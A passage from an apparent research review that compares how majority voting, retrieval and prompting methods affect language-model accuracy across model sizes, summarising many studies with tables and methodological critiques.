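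| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 11 | 14 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 6 | 7 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | not tested | not tested | 8 |

The average saving was a factor of 6.8, though it fell to 3.1 when the researchers sampled with more randomness. On every test, the larger model needed fewer samples, probably because its most common answer was usually further ahead. The models come from different families and one is a mathematics specialist, so size may not be the cause. The savings could also be smaller in ordinary use, because Blend-ASC cannot detect when the leading answer is wrong and would use samples on those questions too.

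When the model had to write its own answer, the error fell steadily with more votes, even on full sets of questions that included those where the model favoured a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the error sometimes rose. Feng and colleagues suggest that a short list of options concentrates the wrong votes on a few answers, which makes it more likely that one of them gets more votes than the right one.

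## When majority voting adds little or does harm

Voting adds little when a model's most common answer is usually wrong or when its first answer is nearly always right. Several recent studies of voting test one of these cases, using either small models on questions that are too hard for them or strong models on tests where they already score almost perfectly.

### Small models on hard science questions

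In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna had two instruction-tuned models answer each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a majority vote over the 64 answers with that of one answer picked at random.

| Model | One sample | 64 votes | Gain (points) | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
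| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.2% | 36.9% | 2.7 | 56.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 27.3% | 31.3% | 4.0 | 65.7% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers ten questions. It has a 20% chance of getting each of six right, because it favours a wrong option, and a 55% chance on each of the other four. One sample per question gets 34% right on average. A large vote gets nearly all of the six wrong and the other four right, scoring about 40%. Accuracy falls by about 20 points on each of the six questions and rises by about 45 on each of the four.

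The number of harmed questions exaggerates the damage because a fall in accuracy from 2% to zero counts as much as a fall from 45% to zero. A question that a model gets wrong by majority vote counts as harmed if even an occasional sample was right, although a single sample would usually have been wrong too. The number therefore largely reflects the error rate, which after 64 votes was 63.1% for Qwen2.5 and 68.7% for Llama 3.

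The possible losses are also smaller than the possible gains. In a large vote, the correct answer can lose only if the model gives it less than half the time, but with four options it can win with little more than a quarter of the votes. Voting can therefore lower accuracy on a question by up to 50 points or raise it by nearly 75. In Bahuguna's results, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain 66 for Qwen2.5, compared with 46 and 70 for Llama 3.

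Qwen2.5's average gain, however, came entirely from the 47 questions that Bahuguna used to form hypotheses. On the other 151, which were used to test those hypotheses, Qwen2.5 scored 31.8% with both one sample and 64 votes. The 47 questions were easier, and Qwen2.5 scored 41.8% on them with one sample. Llama 3 gained about 5 points on the 151, but its starting score was no better than random guessing.

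### Looking for a sign of when to vote

A system that could predict when voting helps could score much higher. When Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, Qwen2.5 scored 48.6% and Llama 3 scored 44.0%. These figures are probably 4 or 5 points too high, because the same samples determined both the number chosen and the score. Bahuguna then looked for signals that could replace the answer key.

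The first was agreement among eight samples. The system accepted their most common answer if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise held the full vote. It scored 36.8% with Qwen2.5 and 31.2% with Llama 3, almost exactly the same as voting on every question, while using about a third fewer samples. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness, especially for Llama 3. Its most common answer was right on 28.6% of questions when at least three-quarters of its samples agreed and on 30.4% when fewer than half did.

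The second signal, the model's uncertainty about each token averaged over whole chains of thought, did no better. Qwen2.5's chains were about 600 tokens long on average and only one of those tokens was the answer, so the signal mostly reflected how predictable the wording was.

Bahuguna therefore measured how confident Qwen2.5 was in the answer letter itself. The model was extremely confident even in samples that disagreed with the majority, typically favouring its chosen letter over the next option by odds of at least 780 million to one. Across the whole test, it was very confident slightly more often in correct samples than in wrong ones. Bahuguna found no such difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison that matters for choosing between conflicting answers.

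Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in the vote, each on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes did equally well on 98.5% of decisions.

### Five votes on very small models

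Bahuguna's models had enough samples for the vote to stabilize. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied voting with only five samples, on models small enough to run on a phone. It tested Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion, each at 16 bits per parameter and compressed to 4 bits. Each row of the table covers 200 problems. The baseline is a single greedy chain, and the last column is calculated from the others.

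| Model | Test | One chain | Five votes | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Ideal selective voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 22.0% |
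| Qwen2.5, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |

The table gives corrected and spoiled answers as shares of all 200 problems. Voting raised accuracy in seven of the eight rows. In the other row, it corrected 8 answers and spoiled 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

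The ideal rule votes only on problems where voting turns a wrong answer into a right one. It reached 109% to 174% of the accuracy of voting on every question while generating 23% to 30% as many answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that voting on every question is the wrong default for such models. But the ideal rule needs the answer key, and its lead equals the share of questions on which voting turns a right answer into a wrong one. It would therefore beat any method that ever makes that mistake.

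The ideal rule also benefits from luck. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, two separate attempts give a 75% chance that at least one is right. A rule that picked a right answer whenever there was one would appear to improve on both attempts, although neither was better than the other.

A practical rule for when to vote can't depend on knowing the correct answer. Yang and colleagues built one that used the model's confidence in its first answer and, in most cases, features of the question such as its length. It cut the number of generated answers by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting. The accuracy figure is uncertain, because the lower bounds of its confidence intervals range from 76% to 86% and the researchers set the rule's threshold on the same problems they tested it on. For the compressed Qwen2.5, the rule skipped the vote on 99% of problems.

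Voting spoiled these answers for a different reason than in Bahuguna's study. There, 64 samples reliably identified the answer the model was most likely to give, but that answer was often wrong. Here, with only five samples, there was often no clear leader. The 16-bit Qwen2.5 gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, and in 80% to 90% of the cases where voting spoiled an answer, the winning answer had at most two votes. More samples would make such results less random, though not always right. Compressing the model scattered the votes further.

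Neither study measures the effect of size. Bahuguna's two models are almost equally large, and in both studies the two models come from different developers.

### Strong models on easy tests

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% with one reasoning chain to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one chain. The cheaper Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA with 20 chains.

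These gains are small because the Pro model could improve by only 2 points. Loo tested Flash-Lite on 250 questions, so Flash-Lite's gain amounts to one question. If Pro was tested on the same number, it went from five errors to one, which is a gain of only 1.6 points but an 80% reduction in errors. Four questions are too few to support a strong claim either way.

Loo's method also had a second model read all the chains and pick the answer that seemed most consistent, whereas self-consistency counts votes. This difference matters for Loo's claim that too many samples can lower accuracy. Flash-Lite's score on MATH-500 improved up to about 10 chains and fell slightly beyond 15. The second model may have found it harder to compare so many chains, which would not affect a vote count. The drop could also be noise. The paper's current title comes from a later version, which has the same numbers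 as the first but interprets them more harshly, as a sign that extra samples add errors to problems the model had already solved.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports much larger changes on 100 GSM8K problems. Voting over five replies raised OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 78% to 90% and lowered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 74.3%. The starting scores are implausibly low, since even a Mistral model with 8.9 billion parameters scores far higher. Mehta cut replies off at 1,024 tokens and, if no answer was marked, took the last number in the text as the answer. Some of the apparent errors are therefore probably unfinished or misread replies, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of voting.

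*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compares strong and weak models on the same 1,037 multiple-choice questions from ten past editions of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Ku drew five answers per question and compared the majority vote with the first answer. Ku also ran each model once in a separate experiment, which provides a second baseline. The two smallest models are "distilled", meaning that DeepSeek trained them to imitate the reasoning of its 671-billion-parameter R1.

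| Model | Separate single run | First of five answers | Five votes | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 14 | 2 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 93.2% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 11 | 7 |
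| R1 distilled, 7 billion | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 |
| R1 distilled, 8 billion | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 99 | 48 |

The distilled models gained 4 to 6 points over either baseline, and none of the others gained as much as 2. Ku explains that the strong models usually repeat their errors in all five samples, so voting cannot correct them. This explanation does not fit GPT-5's results well, because voting corrected 18 of its 28 wrong first answers.

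When scores are this close to perfect, the measured benefit of voting depends heavily on the baseline. Voting removed about 64% of GPT-5's errors compared with the first of the five answers, but only about 17% compared with the separate run, in which GPT-5 made 12 errors to the vote's 10. Much of the strong models' gain over the first answer may therefore be due to an unlucky first draw. An average over all five answers would be a steadier baseline.

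### Reasoning models with room to improve

Harder tests show whether voting still helps strong models when they make enough errors to correct. Althoubi compared a single sample with a majority vote over eight, using four reasoning models and four that answered without a reasoning mode, all with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One of the tests was AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. For each group, the table gives the range of the models' accuracies, each averaged over all eight samples, and the mean gain from voting compared with the first sample alone.

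| Test | Group | Accuracy of one sample | Gain from eight votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Reasoning | 71–78% | 9.2 |
| AIME | Without reasoning | 19–24% | 4.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning | 55–69% | 5.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Without reasoning | 36–57% | 3.5 |
| MATH-500 | Reasoning | 96% | 1.1 |
| MATH-500 | Without reasoning | 84–90% | 3.5 |

The more accurate group gained more on the two hard tests and less on the easy one. The same rise and fall appeared among the Google models of 2022. Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, at least at these sizes. AIME contributed only 90 problems, so the exact gains there are uncertain.

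Two of the reasoning models were Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which Althoubi also ran with reasoning switched off. This isolates the effect of reasoning, because the parameters stay the same. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives *n* wrong answers, of which *n*ₐ are the particular answer *a*, the chance that two of them match is

Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

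If four of six wrong answers are 12 and the others are 15 and 20, the chance that two of them picked at random match is 12/30, or 40%. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the larger Qwen3, it rose from 10% to 19% on AIME and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond.

Voting is less effective when wrong samples give the same answer, but reasoning also made errors rarer. On average across the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where voting removed about 25% of the errors in both groups of models. On the other four tests combined, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

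*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) offers a rough formula for the cost of repeated errors. If the errors in *m* samples have an average correlation of *ρ*, the samples are worth about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight samples are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of samples is worth more than about 3.3. The correlation arises mainly because some questions mislead the model every time. An attempt to reduce it by telling each sample to use a different problem-solving strategy did not help.

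Extra votes can still help within these limits. *Best-of-∞* (2025) reports that on four tests, including GPQA, the accuracy of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss generally rose with the number of votes. Loo, by contrast, saw a drop when a second model picked the answer.

When a majority vote is wrong, the right answer is often missing from the samples, so no method that chooses among them could find it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 recent contest problems and took majority votes among 16 samples. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases.

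Ma and Zhang then generated eight more answers and replaced the vote's answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result. Answers from programs that the model wrote and a computer ran were more useful. When at least six of the eight had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong.

Althoubi's results on MATH-500 also include four pairs of models that differ mainly in size.

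| Model | One sample | Eight votes | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with reasoning, 8 billion | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, 32 billion | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7 billion | 95.8% | 96.8% | 1.0 | 24% |
| OLMo 3 Think, 32 billion | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.6 | 17% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning, 8 billion | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
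| Qwen3 without reasoning, 32 billion | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 85.2% | 88.0% | 2.8 | 19% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 90.2% | 92.0% | 1.8 | 18% |

The smaller model gained more in every pair, but only by two to five of the 500 questions. These differences also depend on which sample serves as the baseline. Against the average of all eight samples, the larger Qwen3 with reasoning gained 1.1 points and the smaller one 0.7. The share of errors removed varied more between model families than between sizes.

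On this evidence, size makes little difference to how much voting helps when two models start from similar accuracy. However, these models make few errors on MATH-500 for voting to correct, and the largest model in the pairs has only 32 billion parameters. The much larger models in Ku's experiment also already answered nearly all the test questions correctly. A fairer test for them would use questions that they answer correctly about half to three-quarters of the time, the range in which Althoubi's reasoning models gained most.

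## Real search results, reasoning and prompting methods combined

Many of the experiments described so far used passages that researchers had selected or written, and tested one method at a time. In ordinary use, a search returns both useful and useless documents, and the model often reasons about them before answering. Several studies have tested such combinations, but few isolate the effect of model size.

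### Three measures of robustness

Cao and colleagues used ordinary search results for 1,891 questions. They took 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO (a set of Bing queries), and added 200 customer-support questions from WixQA and 191 scientific claims to verify. With each of two retrievers, they supplied 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 documents in three orders: the retriever's own, the reverse, and one chosen by a second ranking program. Each model answered every question 36 times with documents and once without. The 11 models were three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), two of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), and a larger and a smaller version each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

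A made-up example with one retriever and three document counts shows how their measures work. Suppose a model answers a question correctly without documents and then gets these results with them.

| Order of documents | 5 documents | 10 documents | 25 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Reversed | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Reranked | Right | Right | Right |

The no-degradation rate is the share of answers with documents that are at least as good as the answer without them, here 7 of 9 (78%). Retrieval size robustness is the share of answers that are at least as good as every answer with fewer documents in the same order. It excludes the 5-document answers, which have nothing to compare with, and four of the other six pass (67%). Retrieval order robustness is 1 − 2σ averaged over the document counts, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across the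 three orders. This value is 1 for 5 documents and about 0.06 for both 10 and 25, for an average of 37%.

The first measure is closely related to the retrieval balance. An answer can only get worse if the model was right without documents, so on questions scored as right or wrong,

no-degradation rate = 1 − *k* × harm rate,

where *k* is again closed-book accuracy. A model that knows little therefore scores well almost automatically. By this formula, Pandey's Qwen2.5 models would score 94% at 1.5 billion parameters and 91% at 7 billion, although retrieval spoiled a larger share of the smaller model's correct answers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be perfectly robust by always being wrong, so they also multiply the geometric mean of the three measures by the model's average accuracy.

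They report that all 11 models scored above 75% on each of three measures, although their introduction claims this only for the geometric mean of the three. They contrast this result with earlier tests that used artificial documents, in which models were much easier to mislead.

The averages hide a weak result on WixQA, which requires long answers. Retrieval size robustness was only about 47% on a sample of 50 of its questions. This is partly because the scoring measures how much of a reference answer the reply covers, so even a tiny drop counts as a failure. Random fluctuation alone would give an average of 29%, lower than the models' result, because the second document count would match or beat the first half the time, the third would beat both earlier ones a third of the time, and so on.

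GPT-5 was usually the most robust model on tests with short answers, but GPT-5-mini was more robust on MS MARCO. Such differences may be due to chance, because Cao and colleagues ran each condition only once, and commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt. Unlike Zhang and colleagues in their test with invented words, they did not subtract the changes that chance alone would cause.

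They also estimated how much perfect robustness would improve accuracy. For each question, they kept the best answer the model had given with the same number of documents or fewer, in any order. This raised accuracy by 15 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by 8 for GPT-5, bringing the small model close to the large one. However, picking the best of up to 18 answers requires the answer key, as does the ideal voting rule for very small models, so the result shows only that at least one of the small model's answers was often right.

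### Draft answers, reasoning and tools

In one variation, Cao and colleagues had each model first answer without documents, then showed it this draft alongside the search results. The draft made most models slightly more robust because it gave them a fixed starting point, but it also made them rely less on the documents. The highest accuracy reached at any document count fell for every model family except Claude, and the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) also fell sharply.

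In another version, Cao and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum. Qwen and GPT models lost more accuracy and robustness than the other reasoning models. They became much less robust even on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where a single passage often contains the answer. The researchers suspect that these models have come to depend on reasoning even for simple reading.

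This seems to conflict with the median gain of only 0.7 points that Ariel and colleagues found for chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA. However, Ariel and colleagues supplied only ten passages and kept the built-in reasoning mode off, while Cao and colleagues supplied up to 100 and measured the effect of switching that mode off. Reasoning may matter more when a model has to sort through many documents. It may also make individual answers more consistent without raising the average much, as it did for GPT-4.1 in Zhang and colleagues' test.

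The last two versions presented the documents as the output of a search tool. The model had to call the tool in one version and could answer without searching in the other. Claude models did better with both, while Qwen and GPT models did worse when search was optional. In that version, Claude and Gemini models searched more than 99% of the time, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 searched 87% of the time, and GPT-5 searched only 33% of the time.

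A model that skips the search should answer much as it does without documents, so skipping should not by itself make it less robust. Cao and colleagues suggest that the tool description in the prompt disrupts the answers of Qwen and GPT models. For most models, compulsory search gave the best combination of accuracy and robustness. These differences vary more by developer than by model size, so changing only the format of the documents could change the result of a comparison between a small Qwen model and a large Claude model.

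### Better models need better searches

Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of factual questions and three sets of programming problems. For the programming problems, they replaced Llama 2 with CodeLlama, a version trained further on code, and retrieved documentation for software libraries. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its two models, so the results compare models by capability more than by size.

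They first controlled search quality by replacing useful documents with related but useless ones, in steps of 20%. The table shows the smallest share of useful documents at which each model did better with retrieval than without it.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 100% | 40% |

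Retrieval helped Llama 2 even when the search results were too poor to help the GPT models. The retrieval balance predicts this if Llama 2 could answer fewer of the questions without retrieval. For all three models, search results had to be better on TriviaQA than on the other datasets before they helped. TriviaQA's questions often concern well-known people and events.

Even with all the useful documents, models got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. This happened on between 2.4% and 6.9% of the factual questions, depending on the model. One model correctly gave 1909 as the year an Indian research institute received its current name, but changed its answer to 1958 after reading a passage that also mentioned the year the institute gained university status. Adding useless documents lowered accuracy further. GPT-4o-mini scored 78.7% on Natural Questions with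 all the useful documents, but 66.1% after the researchers added five useless ones and shuffled the order.

### Prompting methods on top of retrieval

Zhao and colleagues next used ordinary search results and compared a plain prompt with eight prompting methods. The table shows accuracy for four of them. In self-refinement, the model criticises its first answer and revises it. CoNaLa is a set of short programming problems.

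| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Solved examples | Solved examples with reasoning | Instruction to reason | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 | 55.9% | 44.8% | 45.5% | 54.2% | 43.1% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 54.3% | 49.2% | 51.0% | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 60.2% | 58.0% | 56.3% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 2 | 44.3% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 29.7% |
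| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 42.3% | 40.6% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 49.4% | 44.8% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 49.1% |
| CoNaLa | CodeLlama | 21.4% | 35.7% | 41.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| CoNaLa | GPT-3.5 | 33.3% | 47.6% | 44.0% | 34.5% | 42.9% |
| CoNaLa | GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 50.0% | 46.4% | 45.2% | 35.7% |

On Natural Questions, Llama 2's accuracy fell by more than 10 points with chain-of-thought examples. It fell slightly more with examples that contained no reasoning, but by less than 2 points with an instruction to reason, so the reasoning probably did not cause the drop. GPT-3.5 started from almost the same accuracy and lost only about 3 points with chain-of-thought examples. A long prompt containing both examples and search results seems to have hurt its accuracy less than Llama 2's.

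The methods helped more with programming. Chain-of-thought examples nearly doubled CodeLlama's score on CoNaLa, to the level GPT-4o-mini reached with a plain prompt. Much of this gain also came from the examples themselves. The test set has only about 84 problems, judging by the percentages, so each one changes the score by more than a point. On DS1000, which has longer programming problems, chain-of-thought examples cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 43.9% to 18.5%. Zhao and colleagues describe one case in which the model added a step the problem had not asked for.

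Accuracy often changed only slightly even when the set of questions a model got right changed a lot. The next table compares several methods with the plain prompt. PNE is the third programming set, and the "emotional appeal" is an added line such as "this is very important to my career".

| Model and test | Method | Newly solved | Newly missed | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | Emotional appeal | 2.6% | 2.9% | −0.3 |
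| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | Chain-of-thought examples | 8.7% | 7.6% | +1.1 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Splitting the question into parts | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | Self-refinement | 4.1% | 4.3% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | Self-refinement | 4.5% | 2.5% | +2.0 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | Chain-of-thought examples | 4.0% | 14.4% | −10.4 |
| CodeLlama, PNE | Chain-of-thought examples | 16.2% | 15.6% | +0.6 |
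| CodeLlama, CoNaLa | Chain-of-thought examples | 26.2% | 6.0% | +20.2 |

On PNE, chain-of-thought prompting changed the result on almost a third of the problems but raised CodeLlama's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the methods solve different problems rather than more problems, and suggest combining the methods.

The emotional appeal gives a rough idea of how much of this would happen with any change in wording. It changed the result on 5.5% of GPT-3.5's HotpotQA questions, compared with 16.3% for chain-of-thought prompting, so rewording alone could account for about a third of the changes. Always choosing the better of the plain and chain-of-thought answers would score 51.0%, up from 42.3%.

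Zhao and colleagues also conclude that prompting methods do little for factual questions, whichever retriever supplies the documents. Their GPT-4o-mini results only partly support this. Asking the model to take notes on each document before answering raised its TriviaQA score by 1.3 points with the main retriever, but by 6.8 and 6.5 points with two others. Asking it to plan first raised its HotpotQA score by 0.9 points with the main retriever, but by 5.3 and 4.5 points with the others. So a small gain with one retriever is weak evidence that a model can't benefit from reasoning about retrieved text.

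### Voting over answers to medical questions

A system can also apply self-consistency after retrieval. Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, tested such a system on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The system retrieved similar exam questions with worked solutions, which DeepSeek-R1 had written after seeing the correct answers. It then sampled 20 answers, shuffling the order of the options, and took a vote. The table gives the average accuracy over the four sets and the share of errors removed, calculated from those averages.

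| Model | Parameters | Plain prompt | Full system | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 67.2% | 78.5% | 11.4 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 80.8% | 86.3% | 5.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 67.0% | 75.7% | 8.7 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 80.3% | 85.1% | 4.7 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 83.9% | 91.0% | 7.2 | 44% |

Within each family, the smaller model gained about twice as many points as the larger one, but the shares of errors removed were much closer. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues conclude that weaker models gain more. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception. It started with the highest accuracy but gained more than either 70-billion-class model. The retrieved solutions followed its own style of reasoning, which may have given it an advantage.

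These gains combine the effects of retrieval, reasoning, shuffling and voting. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues separated these effects for only one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained further on medicine. The averages below are calculated from its scores on the four sets with five votes instead of 20.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.4% |
| One chain of thought | 64.4% |
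| Five votes | 65.7% |
| Five votes with shuffled options | 67.0% |
| The same, with retrieved questions from small validation sets | 68.3% |
| The same, with retrieved questions and DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 71.9% |

About two-thirds of the improvement over a single chain of thought came from the retrieved material, and voting without shuffling added only 1.4 points. The study has no such breakdown for a larger model, so it doesn't show whether voting with retrieved documents becomes more or less useful as models get larger.

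Voting made almost no difference in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), where models with about 4 billion parameters answered 1,273 questions three times each, with and without retrieved passages. The prompts required an option letter in a fixed format. The three answers agreed at least 99% of the time on average.

A controlled test would give several sizes of one model family the same passages and compare answers from one chain of thought with answers chosen by a vote over many. We found no such study.

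### Models that run their own searches

Some newer systems, often called agentic, let the model decide when to search, what to search for and whether to search again. A larger model might gain more from this freedom because it could make better decisions. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, tested this idea with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on financial questions and a forum about English grammar. They compared a model-run search with a fixed sequence of steps that rewrote the query, searched and reordered the results. Answers improved with model size by about the same amount in both systems.

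This is weak evidence about the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers did not compare these answers with answers given without a search. Another language model judged the answers. On a sample from the grammar forum, it agreed with human annotators 65.4% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 71.9% of the time.

The model-run system could also search again, but it did so in only about 10% of cases, and about half the documents it then received were the same as before. It scored 43.9 out of 100 for how well its search ranked relevant documents, compared with 45.5 for a single plain search and 49.5 for the fixed sequence. It was better than the fixed sequence at rewriting queries, averaging 55.6 over four datasets against 52.8. On average, it used 3.3 times as many input tokens and took 1.5 times as long.

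A better search tool may help small and large models about equally. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) compares ordinary retrieval with a method that organises documents as a network of linked facts, in a system where the model runs its own searches. The network raised the average score by 7.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and by 7.2 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Most of the larger model's gain came from one of the four tests, where its score rose from 19.0 to 42.4. Its scores on two of the others changed by less than 1.5 points.

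## Small models with more documents or more samples against larger models

If a better search helps small and large models about equally, a small model with a good search may match a larger one with a poor search. This suggests another way to measure an aid, by how much larger a model would have to be to reach the same accuracy without it. The size difference matters because larger models cost more to run per word they read or write.

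### Searching more documents

In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents and the model size. They divided about 264 million English web pages from the ClueWeb22 collection into 12 parts of similar size and searched one to 12 of them. The model always received the eight most relevant chunks of text, so a larger collection improved the choice of text without lengthening the prompt. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions for five sizes of Qwen3. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

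| Parameters | 1 part | 2 parts | 4 parts | 12 parts | Gain from 1 to 12 (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.7% | 19.5% | 21.5% | 25.1% | 8.4 | 10% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.7% | 28.3% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 7.6 | 10% |
| 4 billion | 28.5% | 32.3% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 6.4 | 9% |
| 8 billion | 30.2% | 33.4% | 35.6% | 35.8% | 5.5 | 8% |
| 14 billion | 32.5% | 34.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 5.2 | 8% |

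The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% with four parts, higher than the 4-billion-parameter model's 28.5% with one. With two parts, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 32.3%, which was higher than the next larger model's score and almost as high as the largest model's.

These trades worked less well on the other two question sets. On TriviaQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% with four parts, just below the 59.8% of the 4-billion-parameter model with one. On WebQuestions, these two setups tied at 20.3%, and the 4-billion-parameter model never quite reached the 21.7% that the 8-billion-parameter model scored with one part.

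Only the smaller model gets the extra documents in each comparison, too. When both models searched the same number of parts, the larger one always scored higher on Natural Questions. Extra documents therefore substitute for parameters only when adding documents is easier than running a larger model.

Ning and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models gain most from a larger collection, and the smallest and largest gain least. They base this partly on how many parts of the collection each model needed to match the next size up. The smallest model needed between six and ten, while the 4-billion-parameter model needed two or three. But the smallest model also had a much larger gap to close. On Natural Questions it started 7 points behind the next size, compared with less than 2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. In exact-match points, the smallest model gained most on all three question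 sets, though only just on WebQuestions. The share of errors removed supports their conclusion better on TriviaQA, where it was 19% for the smallest model, 27% at 4 billion parameters, 28% at 8 billion and 26% at 14 billion.

Ning and colleagues attribute the gains to a larger collection being more likely to contain the answer. For example, for a question about which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst", the search over four parts of the collection found a page that named Sprite. To check this explanation, they took the questions each model had missed without retrieval and calculated the share it answered correctly with retrieval. They divided this rescue rate by the share of questions for which at least one of the eight chunks contained the answer. The ratio barely changed as the collection grew, so the models were not getting better at using the text.

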